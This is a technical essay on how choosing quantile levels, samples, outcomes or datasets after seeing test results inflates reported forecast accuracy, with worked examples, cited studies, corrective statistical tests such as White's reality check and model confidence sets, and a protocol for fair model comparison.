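The median minimizes expected absolute error, so it is the quantile to score with L1 loss. But if a model outputs nine quantiles, one of the other eight may have the lowest average error on the test set. Reporting that error as the model's accuracy is hindsight selection, which means choosing a quantile, sample or model by its error on the same test outcomes used to report its accuracy.

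A tester who has seen the results can pick the one quantile level with the lowest average error over the whole test set, such as 0.6. The tester can also pick the best level separately for each point, such as 0.2 on Monday and 0.9 on Tuesday. With 1,000 independent points, picking a single level lowers the ideal forecaster's error by less than 0.1%, while picking from nine quantiles at each point lowers it by 80%.

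### One level for the whole test set

Picking a single level can lower the reported error because of noise, a constant bias in the model, or shocks that affect the whole test period. The table gives an example of each, with average absolute errors in units of 5 kWh.

| Example | Median | Best level in hindsight | Same level on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: ideal forecaster, 10 independent points | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
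| Bias: shifted forecaster, long test | 1.17 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shared shock: ideal forecaster, half the variance common to the test period | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

The effect of noise is easiest to calculate when the forecaster gives the same distribution every day, because choosing a level then amounts to choosing a constant. Suppose the tester moves the forecast a small distance d above the true median. The average absolute error over the test set changes by approximately

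g·d + f·d²,

where g is the share of outcomes below the median minus the share above it, and f is the density at the median. The first term comes from the luck of this particular test set. The second is the real cost of moving away from the median. The sum is lowest at d = −g/(2f), where it equals −g²/(4f).

With n independent points, g is an average of n values that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, so g² averages 1/n. The best constant therefore looks better than the true median by about

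1/(4nf).

For N(0,1), f is 0.399, so the gain is 0.063 with 10 points (the exact figure is 0.059), 0.0063 with 100 and 0.0006 with 1,000. Suppose 7 of 10 outcomes happen to be above 20 kWh. Then g is −0.4, and the formula gives a best forecast of about 22.5 kWh, the ideal forecaster's 0.69 quantile.

On new data, moving the forecast by d from the median raises the loss by f·d², with no chance gain to offset it. This increase also averages 1/(4nf), so the chosen level will do worse than the median by about as much as it seemed to do better on the test data.

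This gain is negligible when testers choose one level for thousands of independent points, but they can easily make it larger by choosing a separate level for each series. With 28 points per series, the apparent gain is about 0.022, or 2.8% of the ideal forecaster's error, and adding more series does not reduce it. This gain is about as large as the gap in quantile loss between the four best models on GIFT-Eval's short-horizon tasks.

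### Erasing a constant bias

The shifted forecaster's median is 25 kWh, but its 0.159 quantile is 20 kWh, the true median. A tester who searches all the levels will therefore find that 0.159 gives the lowest error. The reported error falls 32%, from 1.167 to 0.798, which matches the ideal forecaster's. A longer test does not reduce this effect, and only helps the tester find the level with the lowest error more precisely.

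Absolute error on the median separated the shifted forecaster from the other three, but when each forecaster's quantile is chosen after seeing the test results, all four score 0.798 in a long test. Even a forecaster whose mean is 10 kWh too high would get the same score if its 0.023 quantile were chosen.

Choosing the quantile after seeing the test results helps only when the bias is constant. For the earlier forecaster who is 5 kWh too high on half the days and 5 kWh too low on the rest, no single quantile level corrects both errors. The best level is still the median, with an error of 1.167. The shifted forecaster's errors are the same size, but choosing the quantile in hindsight makes that forecaster look much more accurate.

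The shifted forecaster's improvement is real in one sense, since its 0.159 quantile would also score 0.798 on later data. But the forecaster predicted that demand would exceed that value on 84% of days, and the mistake showed up only in the test outcomes. A user with only the forecasts would have used the median and had an error of 1.167.

### Shocks that affect the whole test period

In real data, many outcomes in a test period often move together, as when a cold month raises demand in every home. Suppose half the variance comes from a shock S that is the same for the whole test period, and half from independent daily noise e:

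y = S + e, where S and e both have mean 0 and variance ½.

Before the period starts, demand on any day follows N(0,1), so the ideal forecaster's distribution for each day is still correct. But once the outcomes are in, the tester can choose the level whose value is closest to S. Only the daily noise remains, and the average error falls from 0.798 to

0.798 × √½ = 0.564.

This is 29% lower. Having more points in the same period only lets the tester estimate S more accurately and does not reduce the effect.

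If the tester uses the same level in the next period, the error on each day is S′ + e′ − S, where S′ is the new shock and e′ the new noise. Its variance is 1.5, so the average absolute error is 0.798 × √1.5 = 0.977. The choice therefore increases the error by 22% in the new period, although it appeared to reduce it by 29% in the test period.

The noise formula also works fairly well here if n is the effective sample size, calculated from the correlation between the sides of the median on which outcomes fall. Two outcomes in the same period fall on the same side with probability 2/3, so this correlation is 1/3, and the effective sample size cannot exceed 3 however many points the period contains. The formula then predicts a gain of 0.21, close to the exact 0.234.

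More test windows reduce the effect. Marcotte and colleagues found that using 7 windows is common. If half the variance were shared within each window and the windows were independent, 7 windows would give an effective size of about 21, and choosing the best level would lower the ideal forecaster's error by about 0.03, or 4%.

One warning sign is that the best quantile level changes from one test period to the next. For the ideal forecaster, the best level is 0.76 when the shock is one standard deviation above average and 0.24 when it is one standard deviation below.

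### The best quantile for each point

Choosing the quantile separately for each point reduces the error much more. If the model gives a full continuous distribution, the tester can reduce the error to zero, whether the forecast is good or bad. If F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and y is the outcome, the quantile at level F(y) is y itself, provided the forecast gave positive density to the values around y.

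With nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, the error is the distance from demand to the nearest one. The ideal forecaster's quantiles divide demand into ten equally likely ranges. When demand falls between two quantiles, its distance to the nearer one averages about a quarter of the gap between them. The eight gaps have a total width of 2.56, so they add about 0.1 × 2.56/4 = 0.064 to the average error. Outcomes below the lowest quantile or above the highest add another 0.095, for a total of 0.159.

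| Forecaster | Median | Best of nine quantiles | Best of nine, in kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.798 | 0.145 | 0.72 |
| Ideal | 0.798 | 0.159 | 0.79 |
| Shifted | 1.167 | 0.328 | 1.64 |
| Narrow | 0.798 | 0.335 | 1.68 |

The wide forecaster now beats the ideal one. Its quantiles are farther apart, so it does slightly worse on ordinary days but much better on extreme days, when its outer quantiles are closer to the outcome. Among normal forecasts with the right mean, a standard deviation of about 7 kWh gets the best score, about 0.64 kWh, although the true standard deviation is 5 kWh. A forecaster who expected to be scored this way would therefore overstate their uncertainty.

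A list of numbers can win even when it isn't a forecast and gives no information about which values are likely. Suppose someone submits the same nine values every day, evenly spaced from 8 to 32 kWh. The nearest value is on average 0.76 kWh from the outcome, so this list also beats the ideal forecaster's quantiles.

The error also depends on the number of quantiles. If the ideal forecaster gave 21 levels (0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and so on up to 0.95 and 0.99), its error would fall from 0.159 to about 0.06. With all 99 percentiles, it would be about 0.02. The distribution is the same in each case, so these differences don't reflect forecasting skill.

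Comparing one model's best-of-nine error with another model's median error is therefore unfair, because the median is fixed before the outcome is known, while the best of the nine quantiles is selected afterwards for being closest to it. This selection makes even the ideal forecaster appear to improve by 80% over its own median.

The comparison can also rank a badly informed model above a well-informed one. In the earlier example with weather effect X, the average error of the median forecast is 3.99 kWh for the forecaster who knows X and 5.64 kWh for the one who ignores it. If the tester instead takes the best of the second forecaster's nine quantiles each day, that forecaster's average error falls to 1.12 kWh, so the worse forecaster seems to have 72% less error than the better one.

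Letting the rival choose from the same nine quantiles makes the comparison more equal, but the measure is still improper. In the table, both forecasters had nine quantiles, and the wide one still beat the ideal one.

### Best-of-N scoring

Researchers who predict the movements of cars and pedestrians have used a similar measure for years. Their models produce N possible paths, and the tester measures the distance from the real path to the closest one. The usual argument is that several futures are plausible. A driver at a junction may turn left or right, and averaging errors over all the predicted paths would penalize a model for including both.

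Thiede and Brahma (2019) proved in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* that the distribution that does best under this measure is approximately proportional to the square root of the true density when the number of samples is large.

The reason is simplest to see in one dimension. If a model draws N samples from a density p, the closest sample to an outcome y is on average about 1/(2N·p(y)) away. When outcomes have density q, the expected error is therefore about

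(1/2N) ∫ q(y)/p(y) dy.

Moving a little probability from one place to another changes this integral at a rate that depends on q/p² in each place. At the minimum, no such move can lower the integral, so q/p² must be the same everywhere, which means p is proportional to √q. Taking the square root raises low densities relative to high ones and so widens the distribution. For a normal distribution, it multiplies the standard deviation by √2, which increases it from 5 to 7.1 kWh in the running example.

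Thiede and Brahma checked this by drawing 50,000 outcomes from N(0,1). They compared forecasts proportional to the true density raised to various powers, using 256 samples each time. The best power was 0.5, as predicted. They also trained a small neural network with 128 samples per outcome on data with a known distribution. The network learned a distribution that was too wide, and squaring it reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence between it and the true distribution from 0.128 to 0.019.

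Using fewer samples weakens the preference for wide forecasts. With only one sample, the best forecast is a single central value. But in ten dimensions, Thiede and Brahma found that the best power was close to 0.5 even with few samples. A ten-step forecast window has ten dimensions, so using few samples may not prevent the problem when a tester scores whole windows.

Shahroudi, Lepson and Kull (2024), in *Evaluation of Trajectory Distribution Predictions with Energy Score*, studied best-of-N as a scoring rule and showed that it is improper. Their simplest case is an event that either happens or doesn't. Suppose its true probability is p, and the forecaster draws N yes-or-no samples with probability x of a yes. The forecast fails only when all the samples are wrong, so the expected error is

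p(1 − x)^N + (1 − p)x^N.

With one sample, the expected loss is lowest when the forecaster always gives the more likely answer. With two, it is lowest at x = p, so the score is proper. With three or more, the best x lies between p and one half. If the true probability is 90%, the best x is 75% with three samples and about 53% with 20. With many samples, the forecaster does best by giving almost any event a probability near 50%.

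Shahroudi and colleagues also proved that the best-of-N error approaches zero as N grows for any forecast whose range includes every possible outcome. With enough samples, such a forecast therefore gets a low error despite almost any other defect.

They then tested existing models on five datasets of pedestrian movements, comparing best-of-N error with the energy score, a proper scoring rule. Lower is better for both.

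| Model and sampling method | Best-of-N error | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| SGCN, samples chosen by a trained network | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| SGCN, evenly spread samples | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| PECNet, random samples | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| SGCN, random samples | 0.35 | 0.82 |

Choosing SGCN's samples with a trained network instead of spreading them evenly cut its best-of-N error by 28% but left its average energy score unchanged. With random samples, PECNet had a better best-of-N error than SGCN but a worse energy score. A large lead on best-of-N can therefore disappear under a proper score. These results do not establish which model was closest to the truth, because nobody knows the true distribution of pedestrians' paths.

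### Is best-of-N still in use?

The measure remains common. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) describes its role in two leading driving benchmarks, Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Models typically predict six paths for each road user, and one standard measure is the distance from the real endpoint to the closest predicted one. Many developers train models to minimize this distance directly by correcting only the closest path in each example.

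Waymo's main measure instead gives better scores to models that cover different possible endpoints. Knoche and colleagues found that models tuned to one of these measures tend to do worse on the other, so it is hard to tell whether a better score comes from better forecasting or from tuning.

One proposal is to train a model on NLL first, then choose the six paths. For the closest-endpoint measure, this means drawing samples from the model's own distribution and, before the outcome occurs, choosing the six endpoints with the lowest expected error under those samples. A model trained this way achieved the best results on every metric in Waymo's motion prediction benchmark.

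This is a fairer use of best-of-N because every competitor knows the rule and has the same six attempts. The result is still an error for a set of six guesses, so a planner cannot treat it as the error to expect from any one of them.

Some work on general time-series forecasting also uses best-of-N. The main measure in *TimePre* (2025) is "distortion", the distance between the actual series and the closest of K predicted ones. *TimePre* interprets lower distortion as better coverage and a sharper forecast. But lower distortion doesn't imply a sharper forecast. In the running example, the wide forecaster is less sharp than the ideal one and still gets a lower best-of-nine error. *TimePre* also reports the CRPS of the sum of all the series, which is a proper score for that sum.

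### The hindsight oracle

Some researchers report a best-of-N result to show how much better a method could be. They call it an oracle because picking the best one requires knowing the outcome. *Think Before You Forecast* (Liang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) explains why an oracle result does not measure achievable accuracy.

Their argument rests on the inequality

E[minimum loss over the candidates] ≤ minimum over the candidates of E[loss].

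The oracle picks the candidate with the smallest loss each day after seeing the result, so its average loss cannot be larger than that of the best single candidate chosen in advance. For the ideal forecaster's nine quantiles, the oracle's average loss is 0.159, while the best fixed candidate, the median, has an average loss of 0.798.

Liang and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and the two candidate forecasts are also −1 and 1. The oracle always picks the right candidate, so it has no error. A user can't tell from the candidates which will be right, and sticking with either one gives an average squared error of 2. The best usable forecast is 0, with a squared error of 1.

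The oracle can also do worse than a usable forecast that combines the candidates, because the oracle must pick one of them. If the outcome is always 0 and the candidates are still −1 and 1, the oracle has a squared error of 1, while the average of the two candidates has an error of 0.

The researchers also measured the gap on real data. They used six existing forecasting models to produce 80 candidates for each forecast, for example by altering the input history or adding similar episodes from the past. They then tested ways of selecting or combining the candidates across 432 configurations of model, dataset, horizon and random seed. The table gives squared error relative to the model's original forecast.

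| Method | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.739 |
| Fixed weighted average, fitted on earlier data | 0.919 |
| Candidate with the lowest validation error | 0.974 |
| Original forecast | 1.000 |
| Classifier trained to predict the best candidate | 1.228 |

The oracle's error was 26% lower than the original forecast's, but the best usable method lowered it by only 8%. Trying to imitate the oracle by predicting the best candidate each time made the forecasts 23% worse. The oracle did better than the original forecast in all 432 cases, but it could never have done worse because the original was one of its candidates.

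The oracle's error also kept falling as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 80. Liang and colleagues say the oracle is unavailable in practice and use it only to show how much room remains for better selection. This is reasonable as long as readers do not mistake the 26% for an achievable gain.

### Selecting outcomes instead of forecasts

A tester can also distort a comparison by choosing which outcomes to count. After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that judging forecasters only on extreme events rewards those who always predict them. It mentions the praise for economists who foresaw the 2007–08 financial crisis and the trial of Italian seismologists for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake.

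The simulation has 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster and the extremist both know the predictable part, but the extremist adds 2.5 to every forecast. The unconditional forecaster always forecasts N(0,1). The table shows their scores on all outcomes and on those above 1.64, the largest 5%.

| Forecaster | Absolute error, all | Absolute error, largest 5% | CRPS, all | CRPS, largest 5% |
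|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist forecaster is by far the worst overall but the best on extreme outcomes. Using the CRPS does not prevent this reversal. Counting only outcomes above a threshold gives all others zero weight, and the best forecast is then the true distribution restricted to values above the threshold, which gives ordinary outcomes no probability.

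The problem is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. When the predictable part is large, the perfect forecaster predicts most extremes and still scores better than the extremist. Proper scores that give more weight to a region of values also rank the perfect forecaster first. With a CRPS that counts only thresholds above 1.64, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575.

Selecting outcomes differs from selecting a quantile in hindsight because it changes the test set, not the forecasts. A tester can do both, however. Suppose a tester looks only at the 10% of days when demand exceeded the ideal forecaster's 0.9 quantile of 26.4 kWh. On those days, the median is off by 8.8 kWh on average and the 0.9 quantile by 2.4 kWh. The tester might conclude that the 0.9 quantile is a better forecast for peaks, but any forecaster's high quantiles look good on days selected for high demand.

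*You should not always have known better*, an article on sales forecasts by the software company Blue Yonder, calls grouping results by outcome "hindsight selection bias". In its example, a shop sells an average of five T-shirts a day and correctly forecasts five for every day. The forecast seems too low on days with more than five sales, which average 7.3, and too high on days with fewer than five, which average 3.0.

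Testers can avoid this by grouping days according to the forecast. For example, they can limit a comparison to days when a model predicted high demand, because those days can be identified in advance. Lerch and colleagues note that correct forecasts remain correct within such groups, so calibration tests can use the groups.

### Selecting datasets

Researchers can get a similar effect by choosing which datasets to report. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ranked 13 forecasting methods on a varied set of common benchmarks, then looked for the small group of datasets on which each method ranked highest.

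| Datasets reported | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |

Papers on new forecasting methods often use between three and six datasets. Choosing four datasets selectively could make any one of 6 of the 13 methods look like the best. Even with six datasets, 77% of the methods could be made to rank in the top three. TCN, a neural network, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, but carefully selecting up to six of them could still make it look like the best method.

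These figures show what a determined author could do, not how many published results are misleading. Roque and colleagues also count accidental selection as cherry-picking, since a small group of datasets can favor a method even if nobody chose the datasets for that reason. They found that using six datasets instead of three made naming the wrong method as best about 40% less likely.

The noise formula for quantiles also implies that the more options an author has, and the fewer independent results each option rests on, the better the best option will look by chance. These effects can add up, for instance if an author picks the datasets, model version and quantile after seeing the results.

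### Was the information in the distribution?

Someone might defend using the best quantile by arguing that the model did provide it. On this view, if the 0.8 quantile was close to the outcome, the distribution contained the right answer, and the user was at fault for looking at the median.

When the quantile is chosen separately for each point, this argument defends good and bad forecasts alike. Every continuous distribution that covers the outcome has a quantile exactly equal to it, so the argument applies equally to the ideal forecaster, the wide one and someone who knows nothing about the home. The user needs to know which level to choose tomorrow, and the forecast does not contain that information. For a correct one-day-ahead forecast, the level that matches the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever it was on earlier days.

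A tester who chooses the quantile after seeing the outcome adds information that the model's forecast lacked. Choosing one of nine quantiles adds up to log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Making a separate choice for each of 1,000 days can add up to 3,170 bits from the test data. Choosing one level for the whole test adds at most 3.2 bits, which helps explain why it usually inflates the result less.

A low best-of-nine error still provides some evidence, though weak, that a model's quantiles cover the right region. The narrow and shifted forecasters both did worse than the ideal one because outcomes often fell outside their range. But this evidence gets weaker as the number of quantiles grows, and a low error provides little evidence that the probabilities are right. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of candidate pool that gave the oracle its 26% gain produced nominal 90% intervals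 that covered only 31% of outcomes when taken directly from the candidates' quantiles.

The defense is stronger for a single level, because a model whose 0.159 quantile is consistently its most accurate point forecast may have a constant bias that users can correct. But users cannot distinguish a constant bias from a shared shock using one test period, even a long one. If the shifted forecaster's 0.159 quantile does best, switching to it permanently would reduce the error from 1.167 to 0.798. The ideal forecaster's 0.159 quantile could also do best if a shock lowered demand by 5 kWh throughout the test, and switching to it would then raise the error in later periods from 0.798 to 1.167.

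Another version of the defense is that a person may know something the model does not. An operator who knows that a family is on vacation could sensibly use the 0.1 quantile for that home. The accuracy of the person and model together is then worth measuring, but the test has to use the quantiles the operator chose before the outcomes occurred, because using the best quantiles picked afterward would credit the operator with perfect foresight.

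## How can a quantile be chosen without inflating the result?

The choice of a quantile level is fair if it depends only on information available before the test outcomes. A tester can derive the level from the costs of errors or choose it using earlier data. Reporting a fixed set of levels avoids the choice.

### Deriving the level from costs

Suppose a utility loses $4 for each kWh it is short and $1 for each kWh it buys but does not use. If it plans for demand of q, buying slightly more saves $4 per kWh when demand is above q, which has probability 1 − F(q), and wastes $1 per kWh when demand is below q. The expected cost therefore changes at the rate

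F(q) − 4(1 − F(q)) = 5F(q) − 4.

This is negative while F(q) is below 0.8 and positive once F(q) is above it, so the cheapest plan is the 0.8 quantile. In general,

τ = (cost per unit short) / (cost per unit short + cost per unit over).

L1 loss weights over-forecasts and under-forecasts equally, which corresponds to τ = 0.5, the median. If each unit of under-forecasting costs the utility 4 and each unit of over-forecasting costs it 1, its total cost is 5 times the pinball loss at τ = 0.8, so pinball loss at that quantile is the right score for comparing models.

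| Forecaster | 0.8 quantile | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 24.2 kWh | $7.00 |
| Narrow | 22.1 kWh | $7.69 |
| Wide | 28.4 kWh | $8.89 |
| Shifted | 29.2 kWh | $9.53 |

Planning for the ideal forecaster's median would cost $9.97 a day, more than planning for the 0.8 quantile of any of the flawed forecasters.

The utility does not need to know its costs exactly. If it believes the ratio is 3 to 1 or 5 to 1, it will use the ideal forecaster's 0.75 or 0.83 quantile, and its expected cost will be at most 1.5% higher. When the ratio is more uncertain, testers can report results for several ratios. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018), a study of calls to call centers, reports results for three degrees of asymmetry in the loss.

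The formula applies only when costs grow in proportion to the error. If any shortage also brings a fixed fine, the best level depends on the shape of the forecast distribution. For each model, the utility can then choose the plan with the lowest expected cost under that model's distribution, and the tester can compare the plans' actual costs.

### Choosing the level on earlier data

A tester can also choose the quantile level on validation windows, fix it, and score it once on later windows. With enough validation data, this selects the shifted forecaster's 0.159 quantile. If the bias persists, its test error of 0.80 is a fair result, because a user could have made the same choice before the test.

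Using the 0.159 quantile as the median is recalibration, like the relabeling of quantile levels described earlier. The score therefore measures the model together with the rule for choosing its quantile level, so the tester must allow every rival the same adjustment. For example, a rival whose forecasts are only 2 kWh too high has an error of 0.86. Adjusting only the shifted forecaster makes it appear to beat this rival, but the two tie at 0.80 when the tester adjusts both.

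*Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) criticizes a similar practice, in which some researchers compare models by mean absolute error after training their own model on L1 loss and the others on squared error.

Choosing a level adds some error of its own, because the validation data are noisy. For the ideal forecaster, choosing on n independent points raises the later error by about 1/(4nf), where f is the density at the median. With 100 points this is 0.8%. The adjustment is worthwhile if it removes a bias that costs more than that. A small bias b, in units of 5 kWh, raises the error by about f·b², so the two are equal when

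b = 1/(2f√n).

With 100 points, the break-even bias is 0.125, or about 0.6 kWh.

Choosing the quantile level on several validation periods is much safer than choosing it on one. In the earlier example where half the variance came from a shock shared by the whole period, choosing the level on one long period raised the ideal forecaster's error in the next period by 22%. With ten independent periods, the increase would be less than 3%.

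The validation outcomes must also be known by the time the model makes its test forecasts. For instance, to forecast month 313 from month 301, a tester can use errors only up to month 301. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that information can also leak through preprocessing, such as rescaling a whole series before splitting it. If the tester tries another quantile level because the test result was disappointing, the test windows become validation data.

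### In-sample or out-of-sample errors?

Past errors can also supply a whole distribution for a model that gives only point forecasts. If 80% of a model's past errors (outcome minus forecast) were below 3 kWh, the 0.8 quantile can be the point forecast plus 3 kWh. The errors can be in-sample (from the data used to fit the model) or out-of-sample (from forecasts of data not yet used to fit it). Statisticians usually consider out-of-sample errors more realistic.

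Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, compared the two in August 2026 on 14,407 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. They forecast the last 12 months of each series at horizons of 1 to 12 months, using three classical models: Theta, exponential smoothing (ETS) and ARIMA. They then built distributions in four ways:

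- Historical simulation adds quantiles of past errors to the point forecast, as in the example above.
- Conformal prediction uses the sizes of past errors and ignores their signs, which makes the intervals symmetric.
- Quantile regression fits a line for each quantile level, relating past outcomes to past forecasts.
- GARCH estimates how the variance of the errors changes over time.

The table shows how much each method improved the CRPS over the forecasting software's default normal distribution. The first figure in each cell is for in-sample errors and the second is for out-of-sample errors.

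| Method | Theta | ETS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 3.10% / 2.58% | 3.25% / 1.76% | 3.52% / 3.15% |
| Conformal prediction | 2.56% / 2.33% | 3.14% / 1.79% | 3.67% / 3.37% |
| Quantile regression | 4.59% / 3.48% | 0.52% / 2.30% | 4.53% / 3.91% |
| GARCH | 2.08% / 1.15% | 0.21% / 0.02% | 2.67% / 1.78% |

Every combination beat the default on average, and in-sample errors did better than out-of-sample errors in 11 of 12 comparisons. Producing the out-of-sample errors also took about 200 times as long, because it meant refitting each model many times.

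The comparison slightly favored in-sample errors because the out-of-sample method had 72 fewer months of training data. Both methods also relied on each model's formula for how uncertainty grows with the horizon, so the results at long horizons partly reflect those formulas. Zaborowski and colleagues averaged ratios of scores based on 12 test months per series and horizon. The smallest gaps are therefore also weak evidence, because Corani and colleagues found that such ratios can favor the wrong model when each series has very few points.

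The finding may not extend to large neural networks, which can fit their training data so closely that in-sample errors are much too small. A pretrained model used without further training has no in-sample errors on the user's series, so it needs validation windows. Both kinds of error in the study came from before the forecast origin, so its results do not justify using test outcomes.

### Reporting every level

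If the costs of forecasting too high and too low are unknown or differ between users, the tester can report the pinball loss at every quantile level on a grid fixed in advance. Each user can then look up the level that matches their costs, such as 0.8 for a utility that loses four times as much per unit when the forecast is too low as when it is too high. The tester should still choose the level for the main result beforehand, because picking the most flattering one afterwards would inflate the result.

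Reporting the CRPS also avoids choosing a single quantile level. Zaborowski and colleagues approximate the CRPS by averaging the quantile loss over 99 levels, from 0.01 to 0.99. For the ideal forecaster, this average is only about 1% above the exact CRPS.

### When the test data have already been used

If a tester has already tried many quantile levels or models on the test data, the best remedy is to keep the chosen one unchanged, wait for new outcomes and score it on those. Holding back some series from the same period is less reliable, because a cold month can affect every home in a city.

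Waiting for new data may take too long, especially when the data are monthly or yearly. Statistical tests can then be used to check whether the best result is better than luck would explain. Suppose 20 options are all exactly as good as a benchmark and their results are independent. Testing each one separately at the 5% level gives a 64% chance that at least one will look significantly better than the benchmark.

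White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, developed a test for this problem. Its null hypothesis is that no option has a lower expected loss than the benchmark. The test works as follows:

1. For each option, subtract its loss from the benchmark's loss at each of the n test points and average the differences.
2. Take the largest average and multiply it by √n. Call the result V.
3. Draw many new samples from the test period, say 1,000, in blocks of consecutive points. Blocks preserve the correlation between nearby points. Use the same blocks for every option, so that options with similar forecasts still get similar results.
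4. In each new sample, subtract each option's original average from its new average. Take the largest result and multiply it by √n. This estimates how good the best option could look by luck if every option only matched the benchmark.
5. The p-value is the share of samples in which this number exceeds V.

White tried 3,654 models for predicting daily returns on the S&P 500 stock index, each using a different set of three indicators. Over 758 days, the best model predicted the market's direction correctly 54.7% of the time, compared with 50.8% for the benchmark. Tested as if it were the only model, it had a p-value of 0.0036, which would normally count as strong evidence. After accounting for the search across all 3,654 models, the p-value was 0.204.

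Trying more options does not always raise the p-value much. Many of White's models made similar forecasts, so each additional one added little to the chance of finding a good result by luck. The same is true of neighboring quantile levels.

### Hansen's test and the model confidence set

White's test can miss a good model if the search also included very bad ones. Suppose one model beats the benchmark by 0.03 with a standard error of 0.01, and another trails the benchmark by 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05. White's test treats the bad model as if it were equal to the benchmark. With a standard error of 0.05, such a model would lead by more than 0.03 in about 27% of samples by luck, so the p-value is at least 0.27.

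Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability avoids this by dividing each average by its standard error and discounting models that are clearly worse than the benchmark. The p-value in the example falls to about 0.001. *On the Size Control of the Hybrid Test for Predictive Ability* (2020) finds that the critical values of a later test, meant to have more power, should come from the worst case but do not.

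Unlike these two tests, the model confidence set, which Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published in 2011, needs no benchmark. It starts with all the models and tests whether they are equally good. If the test rejects this, the procedure removes the worst model and repeats the test on the rest. The models that remain should include the best one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The software library arch implements all three methods.

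If many models remain in the set, the data are insufficient to choose between them. This is likely when the candidates are neighboring quantile levels. For the ideal forecaster, a test of absolute error would need about 720 independent points to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the median from the 0.6 quantile.

### Data that keep arriving

The 2011 method assumes that the tester fixed the sample size in advance and that the differences between the models' losses are stable over time. A tester who checks the results every week and stops once a model looks worse has many chances to mistake noise for a real difference. *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) develops a version that remains valid however often the tester checks.

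The method works like a series of bets against each model. Evidence against a model starts at 1. After each outcome, the method multiplies it by 1 + λd, where d is the model's loss minus a rival's loss and λ is a small stake chosen before the outcome. If the model is at least as good as the rival at every step, the evidence does not tend to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. The method averages the evidence over all rivals, corrects for the number of models, and excludes a model when the result reaches 10. If λd were 0.1 every time, the evidence from a single comparison would take 25 outcomes to reach 10.

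In a simulation with 49 forecasters and 1,000 outcomes, the sequential method never excluded the best forecaster. The 2011 method, applied repeatedly, kept the best forecaster in only about 80% of runs instead of the intended 90%. But the sequential method left an average of 8.4 forecasters at the end, generally more than the 2011 method did.

Arnold and colleagues also applied their method to weekly forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths from six models. By March 2024, it had excluded three models at the 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 levels but only two at the 0.7 level. A tester who chose the level after seeing these results could therefore change the conclusion.

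The method is easiest to use with pinball loss and the CRPS, because the difference between two given forecasts' scores is bounded. Differences in NLL can be unbounded, so using the method with NLL requires further assumptions about the data.

### What these tests cannot repair

The tests can correct only for the options the tester counts. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) points out that in modern machine learning the true number of trials is often hidden or effectively infinite, because each result influences what researchers try next. With White's method, a team can extend another team's search using only the best result so far and one number from each resample, but the earlier team must have kept those records.

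Resampling and corrections for testing many levels also fail when a shock affects the whole test period. Resampling blocks from a cold month produces only more cold days. In the earlier example, suppose the shared shock is one standard deviation above average. Over 100 days, the ideal forecaster's 0.76 quantile would typically beat its median by 4.6 standard errors, a difference that would remain significant after correcting for nine or even 99 levels. The 0.76 quantile would still do worse than the median in later periods with new shocks.

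A few extreme losses can make the p-values unreliable. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) modifies Hansen's test for loss differences that may have infinite variance.

A small p-value does not remove the bias in the reported error. The lowest of 20 average losses is still too optimistic on average, even if the option that achieved it is better than the benchmark. Only new outcomes give a fair estimate of that option's accuracy.

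### A protocol for comparing two models

1. Choose the main score before running the models. If the costs of errors are known, use the pinball loss at the level they imply. Otherwise, use the CRPS with a fixed list of quantile levels. Decide how large a difference would matter in practice.
2. Choose the series, horizons and forecast origins, and set rules for faulty readings and repeated values. The test period should start after the pretraining data of both models end.
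3. Add a simple baseline, such as repeating the last value or the value from one season earlier. Hewamalage and colleagues found that repeating the last value beat Autoformer, a neural network, on exchange rates at all four horizons tested.
4. Give both models the same history and the same opportunities for tuning on validation windows, including any choice of quantile level or recalibration. Record every option tried, then freeze both models.
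5. Run the test once. Calculate the difference between the two models' scores at each point, then average the differences within each forecast window. If several series share the same dates, average across them too.
6. Calculate a confidence interval for the average difference with a method that allows for correlation between windows, such as the Diebold–Mariano test. If the comparison involved more than two options on the test data, use one of the tests for multiple options.
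7. Check coverage at each quantile level and forecast step to find out what is wrong with each model. If this leads to changes, test the new version on new data.

The report of the results should include:

- the main score, its units and the quantile levels used
- each model's average score and the baseline's
- the difference between the models, with its confidence interval
- the number of series and separate forecast windows, and the dates they cover
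- coverage below each stated quantile
- the amount of history and the number of samples each model used
- every option tried, and whether the choice used validation or test data
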